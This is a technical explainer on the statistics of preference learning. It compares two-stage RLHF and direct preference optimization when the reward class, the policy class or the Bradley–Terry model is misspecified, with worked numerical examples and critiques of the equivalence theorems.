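# Two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization under misspecification: statistical comparisons

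## What are the two methods, and what can be misspecified?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. In the standard two-stage form, developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to these judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fit the language model to the same judgements in one step. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is simpler and takes less compute because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

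In theory, the two methods aim for the same trained model. The theory assumes that the models can represent the truth, which real models do only approximately. When that assumption fails, the statistical questions are what each method converges to with unlimited data and how many judgements it needs to get close.

### Comparisons and the reward model

A preference dataset is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response a rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the response the rater rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The rater prefers the second answer.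 The triple records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much.

To get from wins to scores, both methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It posits a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ for every response and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

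The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward can't be learned from comparisons. This property makes DPO possible.

The first stage of two-stage RLHF picks a reward function by maximum likelihood, that is, it minimizes

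$$L(r) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

over some set of candidate functions, the *reward class*. In practice the candidates are the functions that one neural network can compute, usually a copy of the language model with a single numerical output in place of its last layer.

### The policy stage and its closed form

A *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The second stage looks for the policy that maximizes

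$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. Beta sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on responses near the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable far from them.

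For a fixed reward $r$ the problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this expression for $r$ into the objective, and for each prompt it collapses to

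$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

**Only this last step needs a policy class that contains every distribution.** Rafailov and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix that derives the optimum for a general non-parametric class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a class tabular, meaning that it has a free parameter for the probability of each response to each prompt. A transformer has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. If $\pi_r$ lies outside the class, the policy stage returns the member of the class with the smallest average KL divergence to $\pi_r$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*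 (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as a projection onto the policy class. The projected policy may still be good, but the reward no longer follows from its log-ratio to the reference.

### The DPO loss

DPO rests on running the formula backwards. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the true reward, and substitute the expression for $r^*$ into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference:

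$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

The cancellation is a large practical gain, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models readily supply. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and minimizes

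$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the *implicit reward* $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a separate reward network. DPO is therefore also maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, but over a different set of candidate rewards.

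Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response some probability. Each reward function then equals the implicit reward of exactly one policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular network can produce that policy.

Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset. In *online DPO*, the current policy generates the response pairs, and raters or a scoring model label them during training.

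### Two responses, with numbers

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, A's true reward exceeds B's by 1, and beta is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

Suppose the reference policy produces each response half the time. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, so it produces A about 88% of the time. Computing $0.5 \times \log(0.88/0.12)$ recovers the reward difference of 1, up to rounding. The policy's 88% differs from the raters' 73% because beta rescales the reward. With the same reference policy, the two percentages would agree if beta were 1, and the policy would produce A only 62% of the time if beta were 2.

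Now suppose the reference produces A only 5% of the time. Multiplying the odds by the same factor raises A to about 28%, so the optimal policy still produces the worse response most of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. The optimal policy favours the better response only if the reference log-odds for that response exceed the negative of the reward difference divided by beta. Here that threshold is −2, which corresponds to a reference probability of about 12%.

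The algebra above never uses the condition, although Yang and colleagues present it as a hidden assumption in the derivation of DPO. The link between reward differences and log-ratios holds at both 28% and 88%. The condition does determine whether the optimum of the penalized objective is a policy anyone would want, but that is a concern about the reference policy and beta under either method.

The example also shows that an implicit reward measures how far a response's probability has moved relative to the reference, so a response can have a high implicit reward and still be improbable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses in a pair can lose probability even as the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other.

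### Three kinds of misspecification

The *reward class* contains the reward functions that the reward model can represent. The *policy class* contains the policies that the trained language model can represent, and the *implicit reward class* contains the implicit rewards of those policies. A target is *realizable* if it lies in the class used to fit it; otherwise, the class is *misspecified*. Because comparisons depend only on the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, two reward functions count as the same if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone.

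**The true reward can lie outside the reward class.** For example, a reward model that scores responses by length alone predicts a 50% preference between two equally long responses, regardless of the labels. Real reward models are much richer, but developers often make them smaller than the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites InstructGPT, which used a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

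**The best regularized policy can lie outside the policy class.** If the reference is still even but the network cannot give either response more than 70%, it cannot reach the optimum of 88%. The largest implicit reward difference it can express is $0.5\times\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.42$, while the true difference is 1. These two descriptions are equivalent because $\pi^*$ lies in the policy class exactly when the true reward lies in the implicit reward class.

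This failure depends partly on beta. At a beta of 2, the optimum is 62%, which the same network can represent. So whether a policy class is large enough depends on the reward, the reference policy and beta.

A realizable reward does not ensure a realizable policy, or the reverse. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes one case where the two are linked. Its rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed numerical features of the prompt and response, and its policies are loglinear, meaning proportional to the exponential of such a sum. If the true reward is linear, the reference policy is loglinear, and the policy features can reproduce every reward feature, then the best regularized policy is also loglinear. The paper's policy class limits the size of the policy's weights, but the lemma does not, so the lemma alone does not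 guarantee that the best policy is in that class.

Shi and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether the reward and the policy are each realizable. When neither is, they split the case further by whether the reward class equals, is contained in, or contains the implicit reward class. They don't cover classes that only partly overlap, which separately designed networks could easily have.

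**Human preferences may not follow a Bradley–Terry model.** Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are about 1, so the model implies log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. If raters choose A over C only 73% of the time, no assignment of rewards fits, even though the majority consistently ranks A above B and B above C. There is then no "true reward" for any model class to contain, so a larger network doesn't help.

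Pooling raters is one likely cause of misspecification in the preference model. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model is not a reasonable assumption for labels aggregated across raters, but they use it for most of their analysis, as nearly all of this literature does. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) lists the preference model as a possible source of misspecification because averaging consistent individual preferences can produce intransitive ones.

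### Bias and estimation error

All three failures cause *bias*, which is error that remains even with unlimited data. As the number of comparisons grows, maximum likelihood converges to the member of its class whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for DPO, with closeness measured by the KL divergence between predicted and true probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The limit is the truth if the class contains it, and otherwise an approximation that depends on which pairs people compared.

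*Estimation error* comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. In the example of A and B with correct models, the reward difference estimated from 100 comparisons of the pair has a standard error of about 0.23. The correct policy produces A 88% of the time. An estimate one standard error too low reduces this to 82%, and an estimate one standard error too high raises it to 92%. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02. The network that cannot produce A more than 70% of the time stays at least 18 percentage points below the target at either sample size.

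For networks with bounded scores, Wills and colleagues prove a bound on how far the fitted model's preference-prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The bound is the sum of an approximation term that falls as the network grows, a term that depends only on how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, and terms that reflect the finite sample. A larger network reduces the approximation term but can increase the estimation error, and the theorem does not resolve that trade-off. The bound also covers only how well the model predicts preferences, and predicting them well does not by itself ensure good responses.

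Training can also stop short of the best fit, which adds optimization error. Yang and colleagues treat this error as a separate quantity, but many theorems assume it is zero, an assumption called "exact optimization". Nika and colleagues use that phrase to mean solving the training problem perfectly on a finite dataset, so estimation error remains. But Shi and colleagues use it to mean perfect training on infinite data, which leaves only bias.

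### Two yardsticks

Learned policies can be compared on either of two measures of quality. The *unregularized value* is a policy's expected true reward. The *regularized value* is that expected reward minus beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. For either measure, the *suboptimality gap* is the best policy's value minus the learned policy's value.

The two can rank policies in opposite orders. If A and B again have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy produces each with equal probability, and beta is 0.5, then expected reward is the probability of producing A.

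| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty (beta × KL) | Regularized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, A 50% of the time | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Cautious, A 73% | 0.731 | 0.055 | 0.676 |
| Regularized optimum, A 88% | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| Always A | 1.000 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

If one method returned the cautious policy and the other returned "always A", the second would have higher expected reward but lower regularized value, even with no error in either method. For any policy, the unregularized gap equals the regularized gap plus a constant, minus beta times that policy's KL divergence from the reference. Judging by expected reward therefore favours whichever method moves further from the reference, provided the reward is the true one.

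Nika and colleagues use the unregularized gap. It is arguably closer to what a user cares about, since the KL penalty is only there to protect training from a faulty reward model. However, even a perfectly executed method still has a gap by this measure. In the table, the regularized optimum falls 0.119 short of "always A", and more data would not reduce that shortfall. Their bounds include the difference between the two gaps as an explicit term, and they prove upper and lower limits for it, which are 0.183 and 0 here.

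Shi and colleagues choose the regularized value because both methods are designed to maximize it and because the choice removes this built-in shortfall. It is also convenient because, by the derivation above, the gap in regularized value between the learned policy and the best of all policies, $\pi^*$, is exactly beta times the average KL divergence from the learned policy to $\pi^*$.

The "best" policy can also mean the best of all policies or the best in the policy class. For the network with the 70% ceiling, a method that reaches 70% has no gap from the best policy in the class, but a regularized gap of about 0.06 from the best of all policies. A method proved optimal within its class can therefore still have a large loss because of the class itself.

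## When do the two methods return the same policy?

DPO is equivalent to two-stage RLHF with a different reward class in the first stage. For any policy $\pi_\theta$ with implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, multiplying the reference policy by $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ gives back $\pi_\theta$, already normalized. A policy stage that received $\hat r_\theta$ as its reward would therefore return $\pi_\theta$. Shi and colleagues use this fact to put both methods in one form, in which each returns the best policy in its class for the reward it has learned. Under exact optimization, any gap between the methods comes from the learned rewards. Two-stage RLHF searches for its reward in the reward class, while DPO searches in the implicit reward class.

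### Both classes contain the truth

Suppose the true reward $r^*$ lies in the reward class, the best regularized policy $\pi^*$ lies in the policy class, and comparisons are unlimited. Maximum likelihood then finds a reward whose predicted preference probabilities equal the true ones. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal reward differences. So the reward stage recovers $r^*$ up to an additive constant for each prompt, and the policy stage returns $\pi^*$.

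DPO also returns $\pi^*$. The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ has the same differences between responses as $r^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the DPO likelihood. It is also the only maximizer. Any other would have log-probabilities that differ from those of $\pi^*$ by a constant for each prompt, and the constant must be zero because each policy's probabilities sum to one. This is Proposition 1 of Shi and colleagues.

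The proof needs data that determine every reward difference. Shi and colleagues draw both responses in each pair from the reference policy, so every pair that the policy can produce eventually appears. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the comparisons for each prompt connect all the responses, either directly or through other responses. If a response is never compared with another, the data don't determine its relative reward, and the two methods can assign it different values.

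### Both classes are wrong in the same way

The methods can also agree when neither class contains the truth. Write $\mathcal F$ for the reward class, $\mathcal F_\Pi$ for the implicit reward class, and $L$ for the reward-model loss. If the two classes are equal up to prompt-dependent shifts, then

$$r_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F} L(r) = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F_\Pi} L(r) = \hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}.$$

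Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they learn the same reward. RLHF's policy stage then turns that reward into the DPO policy. This is Proposition 6 of Shi and colleagues.

The network that cannot give either response a probability above 70% is an example. With an even reference and a beta of 0.5, its implicit reward differences lie between −0.42 and 0.42. If the reward class has the same limits and the true difference is still 1, the likelihood increases until the difference reaches 1, so both methods choose the largest difference allowed, 0.42. Two-stage RLHF converts this difference into a policy that produces A 70% of the time, and DPO learns the same policy directly. Both methods predict that raters prefer A 60% of the time, when the true figure is 73%.

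Equal classes are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If the reward class in this example had no limits, the reward model would learn the true difference of 1. Without a limit on the policy class, the optimum would then be 88%, but the class allows at most 70%, so the policy stage would return 70%, as DPO does. With a single prompt and two responses, a policy class that is too small cannot by itself make the methods return different policies. That requires at least three responses, or several prompts that share parameters.

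The argument for Proposition 6 does not use the true reward. Raters need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs can come from any source, and the dataset can be finite, although Shi and colleagues state the result for unlimited data. The comparisons also need not be pairwise. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the reward-stage loss for raters who choose a favourite from a list of any length. This loss also depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so the same substitution gives a one-step method with the same solution.

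The argument depends on both methods fitting the same comparisons with the same loss. A penalty on the reward model's weights with no counterpart in DPO breaks the equality, and so does a change in the pairs. Online DPO changes the pairs during training, and Shi and colleagues show that it can beat both methods even when the classes match.

### The earlier theorems

Swamy and colleagues were the first to prove the equivalence, for any finite dataset. They describe two-stage RLHF as two projections, one from the data onto the reward class and the other from there onto the policy class. If the classes match, the optimal policy for the learned reward is already in the policy class, so the second projection changes nothing.

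Their Theorem 2.2 has no reference policy, so the policy stage maximizes reward plus entropy, and a policy's implicit reward is its log-probability. If the reward class equals the set of these log-probabilities, two-stage RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy.

Theorem 2.3 adds a reference policy and needs a stronger assumption. Its reward class still consists of plain log-probabilities, $\log\pi$, whereas DPO fits log-ratios, $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Subtracting the reference term can produce a function outside the reward class, so the two methods may no longer optimize over the same set of functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that the best fits among all possible policies, with and without the reference, lie in the policy class. Shi and colleagues do not need this assumption because they include the reference in their definition of the implicit reward class.

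Swamy and colleagues also give an information-theoretic reason to expect no advantage from two-stage RLHF. The reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can lose information about human preferences but cannot add any. Using the reward model to label responses generated by the policy adds none either. Any advantage of two-stage RLHF therefore cannot come from new information, though it could still come from using the existing information more efficiently.

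### How often real training meets the conditions

The equivalence theorems assume that a maximum exists and that training reaches it. On a finite dataset, the likelihood may have no maximum. Preference datasets often contain only one label for each pair. If A beat B in that comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward difference grows, so a sufficiently flexible model can always improve its fit. Both methods then push the reward difference towards infinity, and the resulting policy depends on when training stops.

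Giving the reward model and the policy the same architecture and starting checkpoint also does not make the classes of explicit and implicit rewards equal. A reward model's score can depend on the complete response in any way the network allows. An implicit reward must be a sum of log-ratios over the response's tokens (word pieces), and the policy's probabilities at each step must sum to one.

Even when the reward and policy classes match, gradient descent can search them differently, because the same function may be easy to reach in one parameterization and hard in the other. Swamy and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for the gap they measured between the two methods in a setup designed to match the classes.

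The match may also hold at only one beta. In the 70% example, the limit on implicit reward differences is 0.42 at a beta of 0.5 and 1.69 at a beta of 2, so a fixed reward class can match the implicit rewards at one of these betas but not both. Loglinear policies with unlimited weights don't have this problem, because rescaling the weights offsets any change in beta.

### Agreement close to the reference policy

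The two methods also agree approximately for policies that stay close to the reference, even when the policy class is too small and the classes are not equal. Gopalan and colleagues give the equation for two-stage RLHF. They do not state the matching result for DPO as a theorem, but it follows from their equations in a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the reference policy, $u=\theta-\theta_0$ a small change in them, and $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)$ evaluated at $\theta_0$. The vector $g$ records how each parameter affects the log-probability of a response. All expectations below are over prompts and responses from the reference policy. To leading order, the change adds $u^\top\mathbb E[g\,r^*]$ to the expected reward and has a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 u^\top F u$. Here $F=\mathbb E[g g^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a parameter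 change alters the distribution of responses. Maximizing the reward gain minus beta times the divergence gives

$$\beta F u = \mathbb E[g\,r^*], \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_{\mathrm{RLHF}} = \frac1\beta F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb E[g\,r^*].$$

$F^\dagger$ is a pseudo-inverse, which handles parameter changes that have no effect on the policy. The formula is equation 5 of Gopalan and colleagues, and it assumes that the reward stage has found the true reward. The step is a *natural gradient* step, which follows the gradient of expected reward, rescaled so that distance is measured by change in the policy rather than in the parameters.

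Now take DPO with unlimited data. For one pair, let $d^*$ be the true reward difference and $d$ the implicit one. DPO minimizes the KL divergence between the two preference probabilities, $\sigma(d^*)$ and $\sigma(d)$. When both differences are small, expanding the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(d^*)\,\|\,\sigma(d)\big) \approx \tfrac18\,(d-d^*)^2 .$$

The logistic fit has become least squares. Near the reference, the implicit reward is approximately $\beta g^\top u$, so DPO minimizes

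$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\beta\,(g-g')^\top u - (r^*-r^{*\prime})\big)^2\Big],$$

where primes mark the second response in the pair. Suppose both responses are independent draws from the reference policy. For each prompt $g$ averages to zero, so $\mathbb E[(g-g')(g-g')^\top]=2F$ and $\mathbb E[(g-g')(r^*-r^{*\prime})]=2\,\mathbb E[g\,r^*]$. Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the twos leaves

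$$\beta F u = \mathbb E[g\,r^*].$$

This is the RLHF equation. The two methods take the same step even if the true reward lies far outside the implicit reward class.

This happens because a small policy class can express only part of the reward. Near the reference, the rest has no effect on the policy stage, because the policy's parameters cannot adjust to it. A least-squares fit on reference pairs discards the same part. Gopalan and colleagues state this another way in Proposition 7: among all rewards that would lead RLHF to a given policy, the linearized implicit reward is the smallest when responses are weighted by their reference probabilities.

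Shi and colleagues provide a check that does not linearize the policy. They show that the gradient of the regularized value is proportional to minus the gradient of a squared error, $(d-d^*)^2$, averaged over pairs from the current policy, where the second gradient treats the sampling distribution as fixed. So the policy stage fits reward differences by least squares on responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO fits them by logistic regression on the pairs in the dataset. The two coincide when reward differences are small enough for logistic regression to act like least squares, the pairs come from the reference policy, and beta is large enough to keep the current policy close to it.

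A small example shows that each of these conditions matters separately. A single prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The policy class has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $1$ and $e^{-\theta}$. A and B have equal rewards, and C has a reward of zero. No policy in this class can favour A and B equally over C. The table gives the value of $\theta$ that each method returns with unlimited data and a correct reward model.

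| Reward of A and B | Beta | Pairs in the data | $\theta$ from two-stage RLHF | $\theta$ from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | From the reference | 0.0297 | 0.0299 |
| 3 | 50 | From the reference | 0.0297 | 0.0236 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 90% B against C, 5% each other pair | 0.0297 | 0.0522 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | From the reference | 1.52 | 2.99 |

The methods differ by less than 1% in the top row. Each of the other rows breaks one condition. The row with a reward of 3 shows that a large beta is not enough by itself, because it keeps the policy close to the reference but does not shrink the reward differences that the logistic fit must match.

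With unlimited data, a correct reward model and the same prompts in both stages, a substantial gap between the two methods requires large reward differences, preference pairs from another distribution, or a beta that is small relative to the rewards. The published examples fit this pattern. Gopalan and colleagues use a dataset dominated by one pair, and Shi and colleagues need a small beta. Ordinary training can easily involve all three conditions. A reward difference of 3 means that raters prefer the higher-reward response 95% of the time, public datasets often contain responses from other models, and a beta of 0.1 is common.

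The two methods can still agree locally when the reward model is imperfect. In the same limit, the reward stage is also a least-squares projection. If the reward class is a linear space that contains the linearized implicit rewards, projecting onto it and then onto the policy class gives the same result as projecting directly onto the policy class. If the reward class omits some of those implicit rewards, the two results may differ.

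### Is the equivalence conditional on the reference policy?

A May 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues appears to contradict the theorems above. Its Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response more probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. The earlier example with a 5% reference violates this condition, since the RLHF optimum there produces A only 28% of the time.

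With unlimited labels, DPO fits the true reward difference in that example and also returns 28%, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails.

The error is in the half of the proof that assumes a condition is violated. Yang and colleagues show that slightly raising the odds of the preferred response at the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss, but they count only the labels in which the better response won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the worse response, B, 27% of the time, and the same change raises the loss on those labels. The two effects cancel exactly at the RLHF optimum. This step also doesn't use the violated condition, so the same argument would imply that the methods differ with an even reference policy, where they are equivalent according to the theorem.

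In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does, but argue that the objectives differ because DPO keeps pushing the odds of the preferred response towards infinity. This happens when every label for a pair favours the same response. A reward model trained on those labels also estimates an infinite reward difference, so RLHF pushes the odds towards infinity too. Yang and colleagues compare DPO fitted to one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward.

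The paper does not refute Proposition 1 or Proposition 6, but it describes two problems that they don't address. One is that the policy that both methods target can be undesirable, as it is at 28%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has the same optimum and attribute it to the KL penalty.

The other problem is slow training. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one but still make it less likely. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens as the odds improve. For a pair with reference log-odds of −47 and a beta of 0.1, the weight on the gradient from a winning label starts at one half and falls below 1% by the time the two responses are equally likely. Training could well stop before then. Stopping early would be an optimization error, which the equivalence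 theorems assume does not occur. A policy in this region is not always a failure, though, since the 28% policy lies inside it and is optimal for both methods.

Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward difference divided by beta averaged 0.20. That average corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. If raters' preferences are stronger than that, the reward scale is too small and the estimated failure rate is too high. Length probably also accounts for much of the spread in log-odds. A long response usually has a far lower total probability than a short one, so a good long answer can fail the condition even if the model does not disfavour its content.

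Their remedy is *Constrained Preference Optimization* (CPO). It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a constant $\gamma$ times the average log-odds of preferred over rejected responses. After an approximation, this becomes the DPO loss with a margin that the implicit reward difference must overcome:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-m\big), \qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

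Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal policy favour the preferred response in every pair. In the 5% example, the threshold is about 0.022, and setting $\gamma$ to this value raises the probability of A from 28% to 50%. Expected reward rises by 0.22, but regularized value falls by about 0.05. CPO therefore targets a different policy from standard RLHF by design, rather than restoring equivalence with it. The margin depends on inverse probabilities, which are extremely large for responses of ordinary length, so a practical implementation has to rescale them.

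CPO did better than DPO in the experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to user queries, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder queries, CPO won 32.6% against 28.9%. The gap was wider when the reference policy was first trained on rejected responses: DPO scored between 15% and 18% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%. These results support adding a margin when the reference policy is poor. They can't show whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because the experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF.

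## What goes wrong for DPO when the policy class is too small?

Suppose the reward class contains the true reward, but the policy class does not contain the best regularized policy. With unlimited data, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. DPO represents rewards through the same restricted class of policies, so it can only approximate the true reward. The two methods return different policies whenever the policy in the class that best predicts the raters' choices is not the one with the highest regularized value.

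### A bad response stuck in the middle

Shi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists with an example that has one prompt and three responses (their Proposition 3). Responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ have a reward of 1, $y_3$ has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The policies are loglinear, and the features of $y_3$ lie midway between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$. That leaves one free parameter:

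$$\pi_\theta(y_1),\ \pi_\theta(y_2),\ \pi_\theta(y_3)\ \propto\ e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1.$$

The ideal policy would split its output between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and almost never produce $y_3$. No value of $\theta$ achieves this, because the probability of $y_3$ always lies between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$. A policy can therefore make $y_3$ rare only by making one of the good responses even rarer.

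Up to a shift, the implicit rewards of this policy are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ 73% of the time, which pushes $\theta$ up, and prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$ equally often, which pushes $\theta$ down by the same amount. They split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, which pulls $\theta$ towards zero. Each pair is equally common when responses are drawn from the reference policy, so DPO settles at $\theta=0$ for any $\beta$ and any reward for the two good responses. It returns the reference policy, whose regularized value is 0.667.

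Two-stage RLHF knows the rewards and maximizes the regularized value directly. With $Z = 1+2\cosh\theta$, the derivative of that value is

$$V'(\theta) = \frac{2\sinh\theta - 2\beta\theta\,(\cosh\theta+2)}{Z^2}.$$

When beta is 0.1, the maximum is at $\theta\approx\pm10$, where the policy produces one of the good responses more than 99.9% of the time. Its expected reward is almost exactly 1 and its KL divergence is almost exactly $\log 3$, so its regularized value is $1-0.1\log 3\approx 0.890$. The best unrestricted policy has a regularized value of $0.1\log\big((2e^{10}+1)/3\big)\approx 0.959$.

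The two methods resolve the same conflict differently because they measure error differently. The policy stage minimizes the KL divergence from the learned policy to the ideal one. The penalty is small for dropping one of two good responses, here $\beta\log 2\approx0.07$, and large for producing a response that the ideal policy almost never produces. DPO minimizes errors in predicted preferences. A policy that favoured $y_1$ would predict the choices between $y_1$ and $y_3$ better but the other two comparisons worse.

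The gap depends on beta:

| Beta | DPO | Two-stage RLHF | Best unrestricted policy | RLHF's probability for its favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.890 | 0.959 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.920 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.884 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.830 | 33% |

The gap vanishes once beta reaches exactly one third. For every nonzero $\theta$, $\sinh\theta/\theta$ is smaller than $(\cosh\theta+2)/3$. When beta is at least one third, any step away from the reference therefore lowers the regularized value, so RLHF stays at the reference, as DPO does. This is consistent with the two methods agreeing close to the reference policy. Neither method succeeds, though, since at a beta of 0.5 both fall 0.16 short of the best unrestricted policy.

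If the good responses have a reward of $r$ instead of 1, the threshold becomes $r/3$. At an ordinary beta of 0.1, the methods differ once raters have even a weak preference for the good responses, choosing them over the bad one more than 57% of the time.

Gopalan and colleagues object that the example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The symmetry explains why DPO doesn't move at all, but DPO still does worse than two-stage RLHF without it. If $y_1$ has a reward of 1.1 and beta is 0.1, DPO produces $y_1$ 49% of the time and the worst response 31% of the time. Its regularized value is 0.73, against 0.99 for two-stage RLHF.

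### What the comparison grants two-stage RLHF

Shi and colleagues also show in Proposition 3 that two-stage RLHF is never worse than DPO in this setting. This part is true almost by definition, because they assume that the reward stage recovers the true reward exactly and that the policy stage finds the best policy in the class for it. DPO returns a policy from the same class, so it cannot do better. We therefore learn something about DPO only from the strict gap in the example.

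Either assumption can fail in practice, because reward models have errors and reinforcement learning on a language model does not reliably find the best policy in its class. If either fails, the general inequality no longer follows.

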